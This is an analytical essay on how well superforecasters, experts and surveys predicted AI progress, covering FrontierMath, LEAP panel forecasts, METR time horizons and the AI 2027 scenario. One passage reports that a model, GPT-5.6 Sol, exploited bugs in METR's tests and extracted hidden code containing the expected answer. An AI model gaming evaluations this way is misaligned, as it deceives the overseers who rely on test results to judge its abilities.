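Some participants complained that the work dragged on, and that by the time the superforecasters and experts met, months had passed and nobody was required to keep taking part in the discussion. One disliked debating such complicated subjects in comment threads and had wanted to arrange calls. Another thought that experts tend to overrate the dangers in their own field, that superforecasters tend to underrate them, and that dividing people into teams had made both more stubborn. 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped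 out.

Low effort could explain the use of old data, and therefore some of the low forecasts on computing. It does not easily explain why superforecasters, who dropped out less, were further off on the benchmarks. The institute also gave prizes for accuracy on these short-term questions, although participants had to wait more than two years for the results.

Expertise may not fully explain the experts' better results on AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who fear fast progress in AI may be more likely to volunteer for a tournament about existential risk, and they would have scored well on these questions even without special knowledge of language models. However, Karger and colleagues found that people strongly concerned about AI risk made extreme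 forecasts only for the long range, so it is less likely that worry alone produced the experts' higher benchmark forecasts.

The climate comparison is even less certain, since it covers only two questions and the tournament had at most nine climate experts. Specialists may generally expect too much from their own field, but this is too little evidence to establish it.

### What accuracy in 2024 says about later forecasts

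The institute also found no statistically significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. Neither the superforecasters' errors on AI nor their good record elsewhere therefore proves whether their low estimates of long-run AI risk are right.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes the price of hydrogen, the amount of direct air capture, the share of electricity from solar and wind power, and American spending on computer research. The forecasts will then be compared with eight years of growth or stagnation instead of two. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, but only five AI experts answered, and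 the median for experts of all kinds was 3%.

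## Forecasts of AI benchmarks and mathematics made in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 had almost no past scores to extrapolate from. By 2025 they had seen scores on MATH and MMLU rise from low to nearly perfect within about four years, and two new projects asked people to forecast results on the harder tests that followed. AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, ran an open survey on what AI would achieve in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025.

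### The AI 2025 survey

Epoch AI analysed the survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The 421 participants came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% said they had worked on AI or studied it, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A few participants had strong forecasting records. Ajeya Cotra came third, and one of the 2022 teams had followed her forecast of training costs.

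The survey showed participants the best score so far on each of five benchmarks and asked them to predict the best score at the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which sharply raised two of the scores. AI Digest updated the figures some weeks later.

| Benchmark | Best score shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
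| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real Python software) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

A no-change forecast would have been too low on all five benchmarks. The median forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. About a third of participants also gave 80% ranges. On average, 81% of these ranges contained the result, varying from 70% to 87% by benchmark. By contrast, the 2021 Hypermind contestants had given the eventual MATH result almost no probability.

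A few dozen participants explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI traces the error in the Cybench forecast to two habits. Some participants described the tasks as hard without extending the past scores. Others expected AI companies not to disclose high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at real cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, participants argued that scores climb quickly through the middle of the range and that companies work specifically to raise their scores on this benchmark. Both arguments were sound, but the forecast was too high.

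The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. Before o3's announcement, the median forecast was about 30% below the result, and afterwards it was about 10% above, so the two errors largely cancelled out. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the question, never measured o3 above 18.7%. Going from 24% to 40% multiplies the score by 1.67, and a forecaster who applied the same multiple to 18.7% would have forecast 31%.

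Still, even the early participants expected the score to rise several-fold within a year. Those who expected AI to take over all work by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A strong belief in fast AI progress therefore doesn't seem to explain the participants' forecasts. The survey shows that people who follow AI closely and have recent scores in front of them can forecast fast progress a year ahead. It doesn't show that superforecasters can, because few of the participants were superforecasters.

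Some informed people overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's May 2025 analysis predicted that the best FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by December, and described even 75% as a reasonable forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 293 people forecast *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and the answer was no.

### FrontierMath in the expert panel

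*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. The panel also includes superforecasters, most of whom earned the title in the original IARPA tournament. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 31% at the end of that year, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar figures. The public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%.

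The median expert forecast for the end of 2025 was therefore nine or ten points too low, although the deadline was only months away. The panel saw Epoch AI's own baseline of 19%. Applying the AI 2025 participants' growth multiple to that baseline gives 31%, which matches the expert median. On this question, the two groups differed more in their starting figures than in the growth they expected.

The later forecasts look much worse. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given a 25% chance that the best score would exceed 93% by the end of 2030.

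But an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so a score from September almost certainly uses the corrected set. LEAP's rules call for testing models on the original problems of April 2025 where possible. Scores there may be lower, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If a system that scored 94% on the corrected problems failed every one that had contained an error, it would still get roughly 55% on the original set, which is the level the median expert expected at the end of 2027. Its actual score on that set would probably be well above 55%.

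One panelist wrote that a score of 70% to 80% on FrontierMath was plausible by 2028, because scores on the older MATH benchmark had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. Lifland regretted neglecting this kind of base rate in 2021. The panelist's forecast was higher than the median but still slow.

Many forecasters who gave low estimates thought the fastest progress was over. But on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a score of 19% is still growing at 81% of its initial proportional rate, and the score rises fastest in points at 50%. Their argument holds only if the ceiling is far below 100%. Some did expect a low ceiling, because they doubted that language models could ever do advanced mathematics or that there was enough good mathematical text to train them on.

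Soon afterwards, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* provided better evidence about the ceiling. It reports that when the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, models had together solved 57% at least once. If some model can already solve a problem occasionally, a later one will probably solve it reliably. A forecaster could have used the 57% figure as Steinhardt used the combined strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva on MMLU.

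### Programming problems and longer tasks

LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of problems from programming contests. Its makers keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved 53% of medium-difficulty problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones.

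LEAP asked only about the hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The question counts the best score on any quarter's set, so the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%.

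Todd gives a higher result, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't specify in his text which problems it covers. It could be eight of 15 hard problems from some quarter, or a score on a different part of the benchmark. The institute's 33% is safer to compare with the forecasts because we know which model was tested and on which problems.

Even that figure comes from only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's article. The comment says the top four models had solved one each when the survey asked its question. So the median expert expected two correct answers in 2026 and five in 2030, and GPT-5.2 got five. A system that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. The commenter also notes that the earlier models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The experts'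 forecast was still too low, but the jump from 7% to 33% exaggerates how fast the ability grew.

The panel came closer on a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The expert forecast implied a doubling about every seven months.

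On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Todd writes that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of the year and that AI had already reached this in April. But by LEAP's numbers, Mythos had passed only the public's median. It was 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year remaining.

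### Which group underestimated most

By Todd's account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most over the 18 months to October 2026, and AI researchers underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. He suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18.

LEAP's figures support this ranking for the public, whose forecasts were lowest on FrontierMath and on time horizons, but they don't show a clear gap between superforecasters and experts on these questions. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. The gap was much clearer in the 2022 tournament's questions on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad.

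One LEAP question seems to show a larger difference, but its figures are not probabilities of rapid progress. For 2030, superforecasters gave 14% to a "rapid progress" scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, while experts gave 23% and the public 26%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030. Someone who was sure progress would be moderate could still answer 14%, because she expected some panelists to disagree with her.

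The company leaders' score is also provisional. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI arriving between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come.

Timing also affects the other results. A best score can't fall, so a forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 can be proved too low before the deadline, but not too high. Reviews done before then will mostly show underestimates. Timing can't explain every underestimate, because the panel's first FrontierMath question had already closed with a result above the median forecast. GPT-5.2 also reached the median expert's 2030 figure on LiveCodeBench Pro about five years early.

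Todd includes his own forecasts, which he calls better than most but too slow. He writes that he expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. But LEAP asked only about the first day of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so his 32% was probably a forecast for the end of 2025. If so, his forecast was one point above the median expert's and about nine points too low, a much smaller miss than he reports.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between, and the faster rate continued. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, but on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to 20%. He was adding a constant amount to a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. This mistake matters most at low scores, since a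 percentage can't keep doubling as it nears 100.

### How the superforecasters' timelines moved

By spring 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected advanced AI to arrive later than the experts did. In the eighth wave, the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

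Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Without that condition, each group's forecast reaches a 50% chance several years later.

Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts had. The institute compared 264 experts and superforecasters who had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first and eighth waves. They used the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. In nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters still expected slightly less impact, but the gap had narrowed by more than half.

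This revision counts against the idea that superforecasters stick to the status quo regardless of evidence, but it doesn't show whether they moved far enough. Nordhaus's test is for whether successive revisions keep going in the same direction, which requires more than one revision.

Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about how soon AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the fifth LEAP wave, published in February 2026. Good Judgment, a company that quotes this summary, objects that the full report differs greatly from it. Later in 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best systems roughly level with superforecasters,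 with wide margins of error. If AI clearly passes them before 2028, even the most optimistic group's median forecast will have been too cautious.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians have since solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In LEAP's second wave, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

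In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained that he started with the wording of the question and the Clay institute's rules. The institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. A yes by the end of 2027 therefore required a solution published by the end of 2025. Mayland put the chance of a yes at 2%, "almost to zero" in his words, and expected this to help his Brier score. The median expert's forecast was 10%, which suggests that many panelists gave the rule less weight.

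The interviewer then asked whether the one solved problem gave a base rate of one solution every 25 years. Mayland rejected that figure because the problems are much older than the prize. He estimated that they had been open for about 100 years on average.

He didn't give a probability, but we can estimate one. Seven problems, each open for a century, add up to 700 problem-years with one solution. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the six remaining problems is solved is about 4% within five years and about 12% within 15 years. If one problem were solved every 25 years, the five-year chance would be 18%. These figures include solutions by anyone using any method, so the chance of a solution in which AI plays an essential part must be lower, unless AI changes the rate.

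Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both far above what the base rate implies. The largest influence on his forecast was an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was a serious forecast or a boast. He also allowed for the chance of very powerful AI by 2040. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave about 20% for 2030, and Mayland guessed that they had missed Hassabis's statement or given more weight to the waiting rule.

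Panelists with low forecasts were more likely to cite base rates, while those with high forecasts mostly ignored them or argued that AI had made them irrelevant. The base rate describes how fast human mathematicians worked, so it is little guide to how fast a new kind of solver will work. Mayland also considered the base rate, but he relied more on specific evidence about AI.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated the proof, and Todd expects that this could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". It may have been too low as a judgment about what AI could do, but if the LEAP rules apply to his forecast, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly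 be no, because the two-year wait can't end before September 2028. The Brier score would then be 0.005 for his 7% and 0.0004 for Mayland's 2%.

The 2030 question is still open. The proof must appear in a suitable outlet by the end of 2028 and convince mathematicians over the following two years. After the Poincaré proof was published, the Clay institute took more than seven years to award the prize for it. A panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it. Forecasts of 20% to 40% could therefore look too low if the proof is correct and still be defensible.

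AI researchers had expected even slower progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

### Do benchmark scores overstate ability?

Cautious forecasters could have underestimated benchmark scores while still judging AI's broader abilities correctly. Companies train their models with popular benchmarks in mind, and the tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. The best system scored above the human-expert level on RE-Bench, but Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. On FrontierMath, a system can sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument without proving anything. Most of OSWorld's tasks changed in July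 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare.

These are good reasons not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness. But the panelists were forecasting scores, and anyone who expected companies to train for the tests should have forecast higher ones. People who agree about the scores can also disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland expects artificial general intelligence around the early 2030s, while Erdil doesn't expect it for decades. One of their main differences is how much they think benchmark progress matters.

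Mathematics is the hardest case for this defence. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. By October 2026 OpenAI had claimed to have solved Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other open problems. Some of these claims may fail when mathematicians check them. If most hold up, the FrontierMath scores were a better guide to real mathematical ability than the sceptics on the panel thought.

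The AI 2025 survey also included questions about the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Participants gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for models' ability to act on their own. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Many participants had doubted that a model could give useful help with such weapons to someone with only basic training, and the survey gave them no past scores to extrapolate from.

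## AI 2027 and METR's time horizons: forecasts that extended AI trends

Benchmarks with a top score of 100%, like FrontierMath, are a poor test of long-range exponential forecasts. METR's time horizons have no such ceiling and have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate since 2019, which makes them the closest AI equivalent to the cost records for solar modules. Some forecasters extended the trend at or near its long-run rate, and their forecasts have been too low. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed that growth would speed up, and its forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high.

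### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them all. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

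p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the chance that the system succeeds, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon.

In August 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply that b is about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

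METR plots the time horizons of leading models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. METR rejected a logistic trend because it had seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

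### Three stretches of the same record

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks and fitted the trend to three periods. The table applies each fit to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours.

| Period used for the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for April 2026 | Forecast for November 2026 |
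|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times | 9 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 11 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 15 hours | 93 hours |

The measurements soon passed the slower forecasts. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours in February 2026, when the three fits implied 7 to 10. METR then put Anthropic's Mythos, which came close to the expert panel's year-end forecast in April, at 16 hours or more, nearly twice the long-run forecast for that month. In March METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to a fifth. Starting from a lower figure for Opus 4.5 would reduce all three forecasts and make the long-run one look worse.

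A comparison over a full year also suggests that the long-run rate was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The seven-month doubling time that METR published the next month implied a horizon of about 3.5 hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and the lower end of METR's 95% interval for it was above five.

A forecaster could not have told from METR's statistical error bars how much the choice of period affects the doubling time. For the fit since 2023, the interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the estimates from both other periods. The doubling time also depends on the set of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, it was 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

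The date of the forecast mattered too. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than in the past, but not much faster. This was a reasonable reading of the data, but models released over the next few months made it look too cautious.

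### Forecasts placed between the old rate and the new

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

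Her adjustment was smaller than it sounds, because going from about five hours to 24 in 13 months means doubling every six months. That is close to the old rate and much slower than the doubling every three months that METR's latest fit suggested.

Todd made a larger adjustment, placing his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. A year after Opus 4.5, the old trend gives a time horizon of 19 hours and the faster one gives 93. Halfway between them could mean 56 hours on an ordinary scale, 42 on a logarithmic scale, or 32 from averaging the two doubling times. If the faster trend holds, these forecasts will be too low by factors of 1.7, 2.2 and 2.9, respectively.

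Under the rule derived earlier, the logarithmic midpoint is the best forecast for someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely. Todd's early forecasts could therefore have been sensible even though they were wrong. He writes that he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025. He predicted an 80% horizon of six hours at the end of 2026, about twice what most of the expert panel expected, and he thinks this forecast is on track.

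### The end of the task set

METR's 228 tasks cannot test the 93-hour forecast. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. When a system solves most of the hardest tasks, the results can't show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) therefore argues that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

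Cheating by models has made time-horizon estimates even less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests and, in one task, extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, points out that the task set lacks long enough tasks only at the 50% level. He calls that level arbitrary and says there is plenty of room left at 80%. METR has found similar trends at both levels, so the 80% horizons also test the fast fit. They rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos in April 2026, doubling every 84 days. If the new tasks raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by 55%, as they did its 50% horizon, the doubling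 time was about 107 days. Both doubling times are closer to the fast fits than to the long-run one, but they rest on two models, one of which, Mythos, was unusually strong.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about four months at the fastest growth rate and eight at the slowest. The reanalysis could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the slope wrong as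 well.

METR changed its tests in a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful. Continued exponential growth does not show which period to use, because all three fits are exponential.

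In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own research tasks is about 16 minutes, roughly 1/33 of what the chart implies, and says that it is growing much more slowly.

The growth rate depends on the success level here too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. At 80% success, the same calculation gives almost no growth, though this requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those it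 was fitted to. So Naam's criticism is strong for reliable work but weaker for the 50% level that METR usually charts.

### *AI 2027* and the assumption of acceleration

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. As a result, each doubling of time horizons takes less time than the one before. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far more capable than any person, by the end of the year.

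Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. After one year the horizon is only about 30% longer than it would be with a constant four-month doubling time, a difference well within METR's error bars. But infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the curve reaches infinity in just over three years. With a constant doubling time, there would be ten doublings in those 40 months. Forecasters can't easily distinguish the two curves from early data, for the same reason that they can't estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from it.

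A reply to tdo's post in August 2025 said that the accelerating curve on the scenario's graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When the expert panel's survey opened in April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours.

### How its authors graded it

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored each numerical prediction by pace. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's speed, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario a company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. The increase took six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

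They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average, and summarised this as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75%. Todd, citing a later update from the same group, puts the pace at 70% to 90%.

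The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and several grades depended on its judgment. Progress on coding time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the team's originally published curve predicted. That curve contained an error, and progress was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected run of the team's 2025 model predicted. The same measurements therefore show either a clear overestimate or an almost exact forecast, depending on the curve used. The team also judged that AI was speeding up software research less than predicted, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. For the largest training run, the team had to guess at figures that companies keep secret.

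They deserve some credit for choosing the less flattering average as their headline figure and publishing every prediction in a spreadsheet. Other results were simple to check. They had predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. But no independent evaluator appears to have repeated the exercise, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists independent validation of influential models among the field's gaps.

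Small changes in the grade move the scenario's dates a lot. If reality keeps moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75% they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028, and at 90% from March 2027 to spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which shifts their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

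The grades cover only the early part of the scenario, where its accelerating curve differs little from an ordinary exponential, so they barely test the acceleration. Better evidence came in November 2026, when METR reported on 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, and Naam cites two economists who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

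### Which trend counts as the trend

Trend extrapolation involves some judgment, though people often call it naive because it seems to need none. This table shows when AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, under different versions of the extrapolation. The 50% column starts from Opus 4.5 and the 80% column from Mythos.

| Assumed growth | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
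| Doubling every 196 days | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| Doubling every 131 days | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| First doubling in 131 days, each later one 10% faster | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 89 days | February 2027 | August 2027 |

The dates differ by more than two years, although every version extends METR's data. A forecaster has to choose the measure, the period and the shape of the curve before calculating a date, and one who measured success on real research tasks would get even later dates.

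Tournament habits can influence that choice, because a forecaster who wants a solid base rate will usually prefer the longest record, which has the most data. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a longer record reduces the error in the slope, but only if the underlying rate of progress stays the same. When the rate rises, the oldest data pull the forecast down. A forecaster could therefore reject the status quo, extend the whole curve since 2019 and still get a forecast that is too low, as happened with the long-run forecast for February 2026.

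## Robotaxis, AI revenue and AI at work: forecasts of adoption and impact

Some people accept that cautious forecasters underestimate what AI can do, but trust their forecasts of its impact. Epoch AI ends its analysis of the AI 2025 survey with a version of this view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and direct air capture were too optimistic, which gives this view some support from outside AI.

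But the accuracy of cautious forecasts has differed by the kind of adoption or impact question. Some questions are about how much customers and investors spend, others are about how far a technology has spread through workplaces or gained regulators' approval, and a few are about the output and jobs of a whole economy.

### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a technology that people expected too soon. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Ford said the same year that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% or so of American ride-hailing trips, counting only Waymo,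 a sister company of Google. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars and Tesla's at about 42.

A no-change forecast would have been more accurate than all three promises. None of them extrapolated from a trend, because nobody yet had a record of paid driverless rides. Even a correct forecast of a launch was a poor guide to adoption. In a 2017–18 contest, Good Judgment (2018) asked whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. The question resolved as yes in March 2018, more than six years before the share reached 0.27%.

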